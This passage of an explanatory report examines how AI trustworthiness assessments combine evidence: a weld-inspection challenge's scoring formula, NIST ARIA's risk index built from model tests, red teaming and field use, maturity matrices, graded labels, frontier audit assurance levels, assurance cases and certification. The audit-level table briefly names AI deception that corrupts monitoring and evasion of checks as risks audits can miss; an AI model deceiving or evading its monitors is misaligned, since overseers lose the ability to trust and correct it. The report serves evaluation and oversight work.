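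The rescaling also changes what the weights mean. Performance and robustness have similar weights, 0.30 and 0.25. But raising this submission's raw performance by 0.01 adds 0.4 points to its score, while the same rise in robustness adds only 0.125, because robustness has already reached the good point. This may be sensible, since it rewards entrants for fixing weaknesses, but nobody can work out the real trade-offs without the unpublished points used for rescaling.

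### Missed defects and unsuitable images

The organisers call minimising missed defects a primary objective. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection* describes a larger dataset from the same factories and sets a stricter requirement. A system must never classify a defective weld as OK, which a weighted sum cannot enforce.

Suppose the submission above had labelled two more defects "OK" instead of "unknown". On the same assumptions, and with the other attributes unchanged, its total would fall by about 2.1 points. Cutting its processing time from 20 to 10 milliseconds would more than make up for the loss. The faster system would rank above the original although it missed three defects instead of one. Both systems are far quicker than the limit of a twelfth of a second given in the challenge's *FAQ*, so the extra speed may not benefit the factory at all.

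The weights have a similar effect on unsuitable images. A system with a score of 0 for detecting them and 1 for everything else would get 0.80, or 80 out of 100. In practice the figure would differ a little, for two reasons. Half of the drift score also depends on detection, and an AUC of 0 does not represent a lack of ability. A system that rates every image the same has an AUC of 0.5. If it were perfect in every other respect, its total before rescaling would be:

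0.75 + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.8875

If the rescaling reduced its detection score to 0.1, the total would be between 0.77 and 0.82, depending on drift. In all these cases, a system that cannot detect when a photograph is too dark to judge would score nearly as high as the organisers' "good" reference solution. A cap on the total, or a minimum score for detection, would prevent this.

A system can get a perfect detection score without ever declaring an image unsuitable. Entrants return a number for each image, and 1 or more is supposed to mean "unsuitable". But AUC depends only on the order of the numbers, and the organisers acknowledge in the *FAQ* that the evaluation does not really use the threshold. A system that gave every suitable image 0.1 and every unsuitable one 0.2 would score 1 for detection, although both numbers are below the threshold. Renault would need to test the threshold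 separately.

### Mismatched conditions and missing explanations

The challenge description and the evaluation protocol also differ on the operational design domain. The description allows a weld to be rotated by up to 10 degrees and shifted by up to 5 millimetres, or about 100 pixels. The protocol tests rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 20 pixels, although it describes its disturbances as within the domain. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train maker Alstom, uses the Confiance.ai weld case as a simple example of a domain and gives 30 degrees and 5 millimetres.

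If the tested angles are evenly spaced, two thirds of them fall outside the 10-degree limit. A system that worked perfectly up to that limit and failed completely beyond it would meet the published requirement but lose about 3.3 points before rescaling. A system that failed on shifts of 50 pixels, which are well within the requirement, would lose no points.

The final formula leaves out explainability. The challenge description lists it as a criterion because an operator who knows where a defect is can check it faster. According to *How to build your AI component*, the evaluation relies only on a system's outputs, which are answers, probabilities and suitability scores, and don't include a defect's location. That may be why the organisers dropped explainability. They could have asked entrants to mark the location and compared it with an expert's marking. Leaving explainability out gives it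 a weight of 0, so two systems can get the same trust score even if only one of them helps the operator find the defect. The foundation still lists explainability among its criteria for the larger dataset.

### Fitting the scale to reference solutions

The organisers checked their formula on invented solutions whose quality they already knew:

| Reference solution | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| No errors | 100 |
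| 0.5–1% classification errors and 1% detection errors | 95–99 |
| 2.5–5% classification errors and 5% detection errors | 90 |
| Always "unknown" | 10 |
| Always "OK", always "defect" or random | Very low |

They used the results to refine the weights and coefficients, and added the rescaling so that a system that always answers "unknown" would score about 10 and one with about 3% errors would score about 90. They also replaced precision with F1 as the main measure of performance and robustness, although the printed formulas still show precision. They extended the drift test because it contained too many defects.

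Much of this is sound calibration. The reference solutions provide fixed points of comparison, and the naive ones are an easy way to reveal a bad measure. For instance, a system that flagged one obvious defect and missed the other 99 would score perfectly on precision.

However, the reference solutions are a weak test of the weights. From the solution with no errors down to the one that scores 90, each is at least as good as the next on every attribute, so any set of positive weights would put them in the right order. A harder test would compare solutions with different strengths, such as a fast system that misses three defects and a slower one that misses one. Experts could rank each pair first, and the organisers could then check whether the formula gave the same order.

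The organisers adjusted the formula until the reference solutions got the scores they expected, so using those scores as evidence that the formula is right would be circular. To test it, they would have to stop adjusting the formula and try it on solutions that weren't used to set it.

An overall error rate is also too vague to anchor this scale. A system that always answers "OK" errs on only 2.2% of the images, fewer than the solution that scores 90, but it misses every defect. The reference point therefore has to specify each kind of error separately.

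The timing of the changes is harder to defend. IRT SystemX's *Terms & Conditions* allowed changes to the formula until the development phase began on 14 April, though another clause lets the organisers modify the rules. The protocol dates the changes to 13 June, two months into that phase. By then, entrants had been designing systems for the old formula. The terms also mention three categories of criteria, whereas the formula has six. Correcting a faulty measure late is better than choosing a winner with it, but the organisers should then rescore all earlier entries and publish both versions.

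The organisers cannot have run exactly the printed formulas. They report that a perfect solution scores 100, but such a solution has no avoidable cost, so the printed uncertainty formula would divide 0 by 0. An outsider would need the code and the rescaling points to reproduce a score.

### The outcome and later work on the data

The organisers promised results for September 2025, but they do not appear to have published a ranking naming the winners. The European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) reports that the trust score rose from 30 to 85 over more than a thousand submissions.

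This probably reflects real progress, but it is hard to say how much. If the score of 30 dates from before June and the association did not recalculate it, part of the rise could come from the new formula. Entrants could also submit up to five times a day and see their score each time, which let them adapt their systems to the evaluation images. Very different systems could total 85, including one that scored 0 for uncertainty and 1 for everything else.

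A later study, *Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images* (Chen and Zeng, 2026), gives more detail about costs. Chen and Zeng trained the same small neural network once normally and once with extra weight on defects. They tested both versions on 4,452 good welds and 100 defective ones, with several rules for choosing an answer. One rule, class-conditional conformal prediction, uses a separate set of labelled images to set cut-offs for good and defective welds, and withholds an answer when the cut-offs don't single out one class. The table shows the average cost per image, first with the official costs and then with the cost of "unknown" multiplied by ten.

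| Rule | Normal training | Extra weight on defects | Normal, "unknown" × 10 | Extra weight, "unknown" × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never answer "unknown" | 33.9 | 7.5 | 33.9 | 7.5 |
| Choose the lowest expected cost | 9.4 | 9.2 | 11.3 | 10.5 |
| Conformal prediction | 8.0 | 5.9 | 15.6 | 17.5 |
| Conformal prediction, then lowest expected cost if unsure | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 6.5 |

The normally trained network found only half of the defects. Its cost and recall imply that it was wrong on about 1.3% of images, a lower error rate than the organisers' "good" reference solution had. Yet when it could not answer "unknown", its cost was 33.9 per image, much higher than the 20 for a system that always answers "unknown".

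Giving defects extra weight raised the share of defects found from 50% to 91%, but also raised the overall calibration error from 0.010 to 0.023. Good welds dominate that error because they outnumber defects by 45 to 1. An assessor who compared the two networks on overall calibration would therefore prefer the one that misses half the defects. This is a good reason to give defective welds the larger weight in the challenge's uncertainty score.

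The best rule also depends on how much the operator's time costs. With the official costs, conformal prediction alone was the cheapest of these rules for the normally trained network and practically tied for the cheapest for the network trained with extra weight on defects. When "unknown" became ten times as expensive, conformal prediction alone cost more than the combined rule for both networks, and nearly three times as much for the second. A factory whose operators are already overloaded should therefore replace the challenge's costs with its own before using the scores to choose a system.

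## Worked case: NIST's index from tests, red teaming and field use

The organisers of the welding challenge scored systems only on their outputs for a fixed set of images. In its ARIA research programme, NIST has tried to combine tests of this kind with the judgements of people who used or attacked a system. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the programme's pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications.

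The programme's Contextual Robustness Index runs from 0 to 10, with higher values meaning more risk. NIST defines contextual robustness as how well a system maintains its performance in varied real-world settings, given what users there expect. Unlike the welding score, the index takes its overall value from the worst of three tests, so good results on one kind of test can't offset bad results on another. Within each test, however, the index uses averages.

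### Three scenarios and three kinds of testing

NIST used everyday tasks as stand-ins for more serious risks:

| Scenario | What the user wants | Risk it stands in for | Scripted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Information about a series without plot twists | Release of private, proprietary or dangerous information | 3 |
| Meal Planner | A meal that fits dietary restrictions | Harm from personalisation, such as bias | 8 |
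| Pathfinder | A travel plan | False information stated confidently | 5 |

Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024), in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, argue that such proxies let NIST repeat a test under controlled conditions and give every system the same task. But a chatbot that keeps television plots secret may still reveal medical records. Schwartz and colleagues say each round of evaluation will have to establish whether its proxies work.

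Each scenario had three kinds of testing. In model testing, NIST sent the application a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, ordinary users chatted with it until they felt they had the information they needed.

The rules, called guardrails, specify what an application may tell the user and what it must withhold. An application violates a guardrail if it releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content.

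### From dialogues to risk scores

Seven annotators read 508 dialogues and made 1,582 annotations, according to the full report (NIST, 2025). They judged, for example, whether the application had violated a guardrail and whether its information was out of date. NIST did not tell them which kind of test a dialogue came from, although they could often guess. Red teamers and field users also filled in questionnaires after each session.

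NIST chose which of these answers to include in the index only after testing. The pilot index covers one attribute, validity and reliability, and NIST matched existing questions to it. Because NIST did this after testing, the results could have influenced the choice. NIST says it can build the matching into the design of future evaluations. The field questionnaire also asked whether users trusted the application, but the index leaves those answers out, which fits the distinction between trust and trustworthiness.

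The index then puts all the answers on one scale from 0 to 10. Field users rated qualities such as helpfulness from 1 to 7, and most of the published scores fit a conversion in which the best answer counts as 0 and each step down adds 1.67. The question about guardrail violations had four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so each step adds 3.33. A user who disagrees, rather than strongly disagrees, that the application revealed spoilers therefore adds as much risk as one who rates its helpfulness two steps below the top. The conversion also treats the distances between answers as known, although the answers are only ordinal.

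The annotation procedure also distorts the index. In the design that Schwartz and colleagues describe, annotators judge every dialogue for guardrail violations and usefulness, but they judge the other categories only for dialogues with a violation. These categories include "content characterization", which covers low-value information, and "dialogue dynamics", which covers unnatural conversation. The pilot's numbers are consistent with this, with 964 annotations for risk but only 65 for content and 62 for dynamics. Scores in these two categories therefore come only from dialogues in which a guardrail was violated. They may be a poor guide to an application's typical behaviour, yet they enter the index alongside scores from ordinary dialogues.

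### Measurement trees

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) sets out the mathematics behind the index. It defines a measurement tree as a hierarchy with data at its leaves. Each higher node summarises its children, the nodes directly below it, using a summary function such as the mean, median or maximum. Different nodes can use different functions, and a summary need not be a number. The Confiance.ai tree described earlier arranges attributes in a similar way, but a measurement tree also includes the individual observations and the calculation at each node.

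The paper gives an example with four observations, 1, 3, 2 and 2. If an assessor groups them as (1, 3) and (2, 2) and uses the mean throughout, both groups and the root score 2. With the maximum throughout, the groups score 3 and 2, and the root scores 3. The grouping also affects the result. If the assessor uses the mean again but groups the observations as (1) and (3, 2, 2), the groups score 1 and 2.33, and the root scores 1.67.

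Two trees can be ordered only if they have the same structure and summary functions, and if each function's results can be ordered. One tree then ranks at or below another if its value at every node is no higher than the other's. Greenberg and colleagues prove that this gives a partial ordering, so some pairs of trees have no order. If one application is safer in red teaming and another is safer in field use, neither tree ranks below the other, whatever the scores at their roots.

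This standard is hard to meet, but if one application has no more risk than another at every leaf, switching among means, medians and maximums, or changing the positive weights, can't reverse their order. None of these functions falls when one of its inputs rises.

### Recomputing Application A's score

Greenberg and colleagues publish trees for three applications. Application A uses a proprietary language model to plan travel, B uses an open-source model to discuss television series, and C uses a fine-tuned open-source model to plan meals. The trees draw on answers from 19 field users and 51 red teamers, and on annotations of 196 sessions.

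To protect the participants, Greenberg and colleagues release their code with example data instead of the real answers. A recalculation therefore has to start one level above the leaves, with the score for each question. For Application A, these are:

| Test and source | Scores for each question | Function | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing, annotators | 0, 0, 3.00, 0, 0.62 | Mean | 0.72 |
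| Red teaming, annotators | 2.11, 2.38, 3.87, 3.18, 3.64, 4.98, 3.26, 4.69 | Mean | 3.51 |
| Red teaming, red teamers | 1.98, 2.50 | Mean | 2.24 |
| Field testing, annotators | 0.72, 2.57, 3.42, 2.81, 1.14, 3.37, 7.41 | Mean | 3.06 |
| Field testing, users | 1.67, 3.33, 1.67, 1.67, 3.33 | Median | 1.67 |

The published figure for red-team annotators is 3.52, and rounding explains the difference. The next step averages the two sources within each test:

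- Model testing: 0.72, because it has annotators only
- Red teaming: (3.52 + 2.24) / 2 = 2.88
- Field testing: (3.06 + 1.67) / 2 = 2.365, published as 2.36

The root takes the maximum of the three, so Application A's index is 2.88.

These functions match the paper, which specifies the maximum at the root and the mean for each test. Below that, it specifies the mean or, for field testing only, the median. The paper's summary doesn't specify which field-testing scores use the median, but the annotators' median would be 2.81 and the published score is 3.06, so the median can only apply to the users' answers. The same combination of functions reproduces the scores for B and C.

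Equal weighting at each step gives individual questions unequal weights. In Application A's red-teaming score, red teamers' answers and annotators' answers each make up half. Red teamers answered two questions and annotators answered eight, so each question counts for a quarter of the score in the first group and a sixteenth in the second. The number of attacks that a red teamer reports as successful therefore counts four times as much as an annotator's judgement that the application violated a guardrail. If NIST used the number of successes, as the published label suggests, the score also depends on how many attacks people tried. The questionnaire recorded that number too, so a success rate would be easy to calculate.

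### What each summary function assumes

The following table shows the results of applying different functions to the published scores. NIST warns against comparing columns, because each covers a different application and task. Changes within a column, however, show how much the choice of function affects the result.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
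| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **Maximum of the three tests (published)** | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| **Mean of the three tests** | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |
| **Published method, but with means for field users' answers** | 2.88 | 3.55 | 6.30 |
| **Maximum at every level above the question scores** | 7.41 | 7.42 | 9.00 |

Taking the mean treats the three tests as equally important and lets a good result on one make up for a bad result on another. Application A's 0.72 on scripted prompts lowers its total from 2.62, the mean of the other two tests, to 1.99, even though there were only five prompts. Taking the maximum prevents a low score on an easy test from hiding a problem that another test reveals. Schwartz and colleagues planned the index partly to stop strengths in one dimension from obscuring weaknesses in an unrelated one.

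Taking the maximum assumes that a given score is equally bad on every test. A red-teaming score of 2.88 comes partly from people who were trying to make the application fail, whereas a field-testing score of 2.36 comes from people who wanted its help. Treating the two alike may be reasonable for a public chatbot that attracts constant attacks. A company that offers a travel planner only to its own staff would probably care more about the field result. It could weight the tests by how often it expects each situation to occur, as long as it also set a limit for rare but serious failures.

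The maximum also tends to overstate risk when scores are uncertain, because it favors scores that error has pushed upward. Suppose an application's true risk is 3 on all three tests, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three scores would then average about 3.85. This bias grows as the samples get smaller.

The median is harder to justify for field users. Application B's users gave it 5.00 each for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, 1.67 for inaccuracy, and 0 for revealing spoilers. The median of these five scores is 5.00, so the two good results have no effect on it. With the mean, 3.33, the field-testing score would be 3.46 instead of 4.29, and red teaming would determine the index. A median is useful for reducing the influence of a few odd answers to the same question, but these scores answer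 different questions, and an assessor shouldn't ignore the low score for spoilers as an outlier.

Averaging below the root also lets good scores offset bad ones, which the maximum was meant to prevent. Application B scored 5.40 for guardrail violations in red teaming, but its overall red-teaming score was only 3.55. A hospital using the index for a chatbot that handles patients' records would want to see the guardrail score separately, because pleasant conversation doesn't reduce the harm of leaking a diagnosis. Taking the maximum at every level would overcorrect. Applications A and B would then score 7.41 and 7.42 because of one question about low-value information.

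All three applications scored 4.69 on that question in red teaming, and 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing. Three different models working on three different tasks would be unlikely to produce such similar results. Whatever the cause, a question that gives every application the same score raises the index without helping anyone tell the applications apart.

### Where the sources disagree

Application C scored 6.30 on scripted prompts but only 2.80 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the model may struggle with isolated automated prompts, or the prompts may not resemble how people plan meals.

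The annotators' scores help to separate these explanations, because they answered the same five questions about both kinds of dialogue:

| Application C, annotators' scores | Model testing | Field testing |
|---|---|---|
| Did not operate as claimed | 9.00 | 1.88 |
| Query not represented in response | 7.00 | 2.92 |
| Guardrail violation | 5.33 | 2.50 |
| Out-of-date information | 4.24 | 5.12 |
| User dissatisfaction | 5.95 | 1.79 |
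| **Mean** | **6.30** | **2.84** |

Most of the gap remains when users' opinions are left out, so it cannot be mainly due to users failing to notice problems. Either the dialogues themselves must have differed, or the small sample of scripted prompts was unrepresentative.

Some of the prompts suggest that the script was at fault. In one, the user says they were "expecting some cheese in the ingredients" and asks whether it should be included. Another begins "Actually, this is what I meant". If the application received these without the earlier conversation, it had little basis for identifying what the user was referring to. NIST could check by sending the same requests in a complete conversation and having annotators score the results. Until then, a developer who saw only the 6.30 might spend months trying to fix the model when the problem was in the test.

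Application B shows a different disagreement. Its field users strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers, yet annotators gave the same kind of dialogue 3.26 for guardrail violations. Perhaps the users had not seen the series and didn't recognise the spoilers. Or the application may have withheld harmless information, which annotators would count as a violation and users would experience as unhelpfulness. The users' three scores of 5.00 fit this second explanation well. The guardrail is too weak under the first explanation and too strict under the second, so a developer would have to read the dialogues before changing anything.

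Annotators also disagreed among themselves. NIST's procedure is to discuss discrepancies and resolve them by consensus where possible, which it calls calibration. The labels for guardrail violations changed considerably:

| Did the application violate a guardrail? | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | – |
| No determination, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 | – |
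| **Share of yes among definite answers** | **29%** | **18%** |

The totals differ, so the fall from 29% to 18% may be partly due to which dialogues each set includes, as well as to annotators changing their minds. Still, if an assessor multiplied the share of violations by ten to get a score, calibration would lower that score from 2.9 to 1.8. This drop is larger than the difference between Application A's scores for red teaming and field testing. Before calibration, about a third of the annotations had no definite answer. Reporting an index to two decimal places therefore suggests far more agreement than these labels support.

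Schwartz and colleagues propose recording the different answers separately when annotators can't reach consensus, instead of taking a majority vote. This is sensible because disagreement can reveal that a guardrail is ambiguous. But that information is lost once a node higher in the tree averages the answers.

### Limits on its use and work since the pilot

The pilot index includes no margin of error. This is a serious gap for Application C because its samples are small and its index comes entirely from the scripted prompts. If an application violated its guardrail in five of eight dialogues, the observed rate would be 63%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 31% to 86%. NIST says it is working on ways to carry such uncertainty up through the tree and intends to explore weighting the inputs.

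Greenberg and colleagues therefore consider the trees better suited to describing one application than to ranking several. The ordering rule supports their caution. B's tree has a different structure from the other two because annotators scored B's red-team dialogues on a question about failing to adapt to the user, for which A and C have no data. The trees for A and C have the same questions, and A's index is much lower, but A scored higher at six nodes, including guardrail violations in field testing (3.42 for A and 2.50 for C). The rule would therefore not rank A's tree below C's, even if both applications had planned the same meals.

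NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* also excludes using the index for operations, oversight, reporting or certification. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, who leads the NIST division responsible for the programme, says that a single number is often insufficient for such complex systems. He describes the tree as a way to zoom in on particular behaviour or out to an overall score, and says that later versions will let agencies and industries adapt the scores to the risks they are willing to accept. That would make the index more useful to each of them, but scores from organisations with different settings would no longer be comparable.

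NIST does not appear to have published results from a second round of ARIA. In a March update on its AI work, NIST (2026) still included ARIA in its current research, but the programme's resource page, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, lists material only for the pilot. The agency has also started related projects, and in July NIST (2026) published a road map for a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. The ARIA pilot's scripted prompts are now public, so a developer could train a model to answer them well. Testing on unseen data would avoid this weakness.

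The TEVV-Athlon draft of August 2026 also combines several kinds of evidence. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes the draft's four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. They choose a set of test events and tools, and link the resulting data to the concepts they want to measure. An organisation that did this before testing would avoid the pilot's problem of choosing questions late. It could also set the summary functions in advance and ask the same questions in every test, so that a difference between two scores reflects the application's behaviour.

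## Combining evidence by grades, levels and structured arguments

The welding challenge and NIST's pilot both turned their evidence into numbers. Some assessors instead sort evidence into grades and combine the grades using a rule, or write out why the evidence supports a conclusion. They don't have to decide how many points of accuracy a complete set of records is worth. But a grade can hide as much as an average, depending on the rule used to produce it.

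### A maturity matrix with a weakest-link rule

Kim and colleagues use a maturity matrix to grade how an organisation built and ran a system. The matrix is a table that describes poor and good practice on 41 topics, from the project's purpose to its maintenance. The assessor grades each topic as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading, once for the team's process and once for the outcome. In the process grade for monitoring, a team is lagging if it has not thought about the subject, basic if it has missed a critical aspect, intermediate if it has considered every critical aspect, and industry-leading if it also plans regular interviews with users and affected people.

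The topics belong to five stages of a system's life, and a rule turns the grades in each stage into a rating:

| Grades in the stage | Rating |
|---|---|
| The assessor couldn't grade something for lack of access | 1: inadequate access |
| Otherwise, at least one is lagging | 2: below baseline expectations |
| Otherwise, at least one is basic | 3: meets the baseline, but evidence of best practice is lacking |
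| All are intermediate or better | 4: meets best practice |

The system's overall rating is that of its lowest-rated stage, as with the minimum rule for scores. This loses detail, because a system with one lagging grade and 81 industry-leading ones gets a 2, the same as a system with 82 lagging grades. The report template partly makes up for this by printing every grade underneath the overall rating, with recommendations taken from the description of the next grade up.

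The scale also mixes how good a system is with how much the assessor could see. Because a lack of access overrides everything else, a company with a lagging grade could withhold one document and turn "below baseline expectations" into "inadequate access", which readers may find less damning.

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. They interviewed four employees about a document-tagging tool at a large private firm, and seven people about a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. They found problems that an accuracy test would have missed. The firm's leaders had pushed for the tagging tool because they wanted to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was feasible. The team had not properly consulted the intended users, who received the tool poorly. At the agency, one user wanted to know how the housing tool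 affected people but had no way to find out.

The trials provide much less evidence about the grades. Kim and colleagues used the first case to help design the matrix. They did not collect the data, performance results or documents needed to grade outcomes in either case, so both systems would have received a 1 under their rule.

Six experts also judged the framework after a short presentation. Most considered it comprehensive, but three expected errors, partly because assessors' judgements might differ. One expert couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Having two assessors grade the same system separately would show how much their judgements differ.

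### Risk judgements and graded labels

The German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS first published its AI assessment catalogue in 2021. The catalogue has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and privacy. For each dimension, the assessor decides whether the possible harm is low, medium or high. If it is medium or high, the developer analyses the specific risks, sets objectives, and documents the measures taken to meet them. The assessor then judges whether the remaining risk in that dimension is acceptable.

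In a final step, assessors look for conflicts between the dimensions. For example, if the hospital keeps every X-ray to monitor its tool, it can detect a rising miss rate sooner, but a data breach would expose more patients. Under the catalogue, assessors make a reasoned judgement about such conflicts instead of applying a set rate for trading one dimension against another. This suits conflicts particular to one hospital but works less well for comparing suppliers, since two careful assessors could accept different remaining risks.

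VDE SPEC 90012, published in 2022 by the German engineering association VDE, is easier to use for comparison. It divides each of five values (transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability) into criteria, then into questions with observable answers. Each value receives a letter grade from A to G, like the energy label on a refrigerator. The specification sets no minimum grades, so a buyer can decide which ones to require. The hospital might ask for at least a B in reliability and a C in privacy.

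Keeping the letter grades separate prevents a high grade for reliability from offsetting a low grade for privacy. However, each grade still combines several answers, and an A for privacy is not necessarily as satisfactory as an A for fairness.

### Levels that grade the examination

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most capable AI. Each level indicates how deeply auditors examined a company and how confident they can be in their conclusions.

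| Level | Typical length | What the auditors can examine | What they can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system from outside, with some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs and training data, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
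| AAL-3, high | Years | The inner workings of all models, and any process or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

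An assurance level describes how confident auditors are in their conclusions, not how safe the company is. In an AAL-3 audit, they could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. A favourable AAL-1 report might mean only that they found no evidence of a dangerous ability in three weeks of testing. Keeping confidence separate from quality avoids the confusion in Kim and colleagues' ratings, provided that nobody advertises "AAL-2" as a grade for the product.

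The levels also address scope, because an accurate audit of one system can still give a misleading picture of the company. Auditors might test the public chatbot while staff use an internal version with fewer safeguards, or test settings that the company changes the following week. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover whole companies, including their computing hardware and how they make decisions.

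Some supporters of the scheme have a commercial interest in more auditing. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that the AI Underwriting Company is one of the funders of AVERI, the institute behind the proposal. Two of the paper's co-authors work for that company.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. A safety case is an assurance case whose claim is about safety. Nuclear and aviation engineers used safety cases long before AI developers did.

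Suppose the supplier of the hospital's first X-ray tool releases an update to reduce the number of women's cases it misses. The hospital could set out its case like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On frontal images of adults from the hospital's fixed scanners, the tool misses no more than 6% of suspicious images from men and no more than 6% from women |
| Argument | The claim holds if the tool met both limits in a test, the test images resemble those the hospital now takes, and the hospital runs the version it tested |
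| Evidence | The tool missed 30 of 1,000 suspicious images from men and 40 of 1,000 from women; staff drew them at random from last year's records; the version numbers match |
| Counter-evidence | The hospital replaced one scanner in the spring, and the tool missed 20 of 200 suspicious images from the new one |

If an assessor pooled all 2,200 images, the miss rate would be 4.1%, well within the limit. In the assurance case, however, the new result contradicts a specific step, the assumption that last year's images resemble this year's. The miss rate on the new scanner is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6.6% to 14.9%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The hospital can exclude that scanner from the claim, ask the supplier to fix the problem and test again, or abandon the claim, but it can't use good results from elsewhere to offset the finding.

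The main danger is that people who write a case usually want it to succeed. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that a general assumption that the aircraft was safe had undermined its safety case. The hospital should therefore assign someone outside the project to find counter-evidence, and record the objections with the answers.

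A second weakness, more important for comparison, is that a buyer has no simple way to rank two suppliers that present sound cases for different claims. The hospital can help by writing one claim and asking every supplier to argue for it.

### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers have tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in a case. One method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each claim depends on the claims and evidence below it. The result depends on how the doubts about those claims are related, which is often what the assessor knows least about. Suppose the hospital is 90% confident in each of the three conditions in its argument and needs all of them to hold. If its doubts are independent, its confidence in the overall claim is 0.9³, or 73%. If the conditions could only fail together, its confidence is 90%, and if no two of them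 could fail together, it is 70%.

Belief functions are an alternative that separates doubt from ignorance. An assessor might assign 60% of belief to a claim, 10% to its negation, and leave 30% uncommitted. The claim's probability then lies between 60% and 90%. A single probability of 50% could mean either that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is none.

But combining belief functions can give strange results. In a well-known example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives 1% to a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives 1% to a tumour. The standard rule for combining beliefs discards the combinations that conflict and rescales the rest to 100%. The tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, so the rule gives it 100%. If each doctor moves one percentage point from the favoured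 diagnosis to "uncommitted", the rule gives the tumour 1.5% and meningitis and concussion 49% each.

The main objection to these methods is that nobody has shown they work. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the published proposals and found that proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. They also showed that the methods could produce implausible answers, and concluded that the methods needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

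Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to establish that the argument is logically sound and leaves no known objection unanswered before they use probabilities to compare the strength of different pieces of evidence. A number can then help the hospital decide which doubt to investigate next, and an error in it does limited damage. This answers the objection to using numbers to guide the people building a case, but it doesn't justify a rule such as "release the tool if confidence exceeds 95%". That rule would need evidence that claims given 95% confidence turn out to be true about 95% of the time.

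### Certification that lets buyers rank systems

Few buyers have time to read a full assurance case. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, July 2026) argues for independent certificates that buyers can use to rank systems by trustworthiness. It compares the AI market to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". If buyers can't tell good products from bad ones with the same marketing, they discount every claim, and a firm that spends more on safety can't charge more for it. Voluntary disclosure doesn't solve this, because a company that documents its weaknesses helps its competitors and anyone who wants to sue it.

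Papakonstantinou and colleagues assessed ten existing instruments, including laws, standards and labels. They rated only the Swiss Digital Trust Label as strong at giving the market a usable signal, and they rated none as strong on real-world impact. They point out that a system could satisfy the EU's AI Act, NIST's framework and the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 without measurably benefiting anyone.

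One proposal is a tiered system in which the lowest tier would rely on evidence that many responsible companies already produce, such as test results, monitoring logs and incident records. Higher tiers would require stronger evidence that the system improves people's lives in use. Independent bodies would assess deployed systems throughout their lifetimes, along with the people and procedures around them.

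Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer three objections:

- **Companies lack the means to measure all this.** Much of the evidence already exists, they reply, and the remaining task is to standardise and verify it.
- **Law has more authority than a voluntary certificate.** They accept this, but argue that certification can work while legislation catches up. Connecticut passed a law in 2026 for a pilot programme of independent verification organisations.
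- **Buyers may not care.** They concede that a certificate has little effect unless procurement rules, insurers and investors use it. SOC 2, a security audit for companies that handle customers' data, became practically compulsory because large customers began to demand it.

The reply about evidence is weaker for the higher tiers. Test logs can't show whether patients live longer, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge that there is no mature set of measures for benefit.

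Ranking systems into tiers can hide differences between systems in the same tier. One model for such tiers is LEED, a rating for green buildings that adds up points for energy, water, materials and other features. A building needs at least 60 of 110 points for the Gold level, and two Gold buildings may have earned their points in different ways. LEED also has compulsory requirements, but once a building meets those, its level reflects only its total score. An AI certificate built like this would let strengths in some areas hide weaknesses in others, as a weighted sum does.

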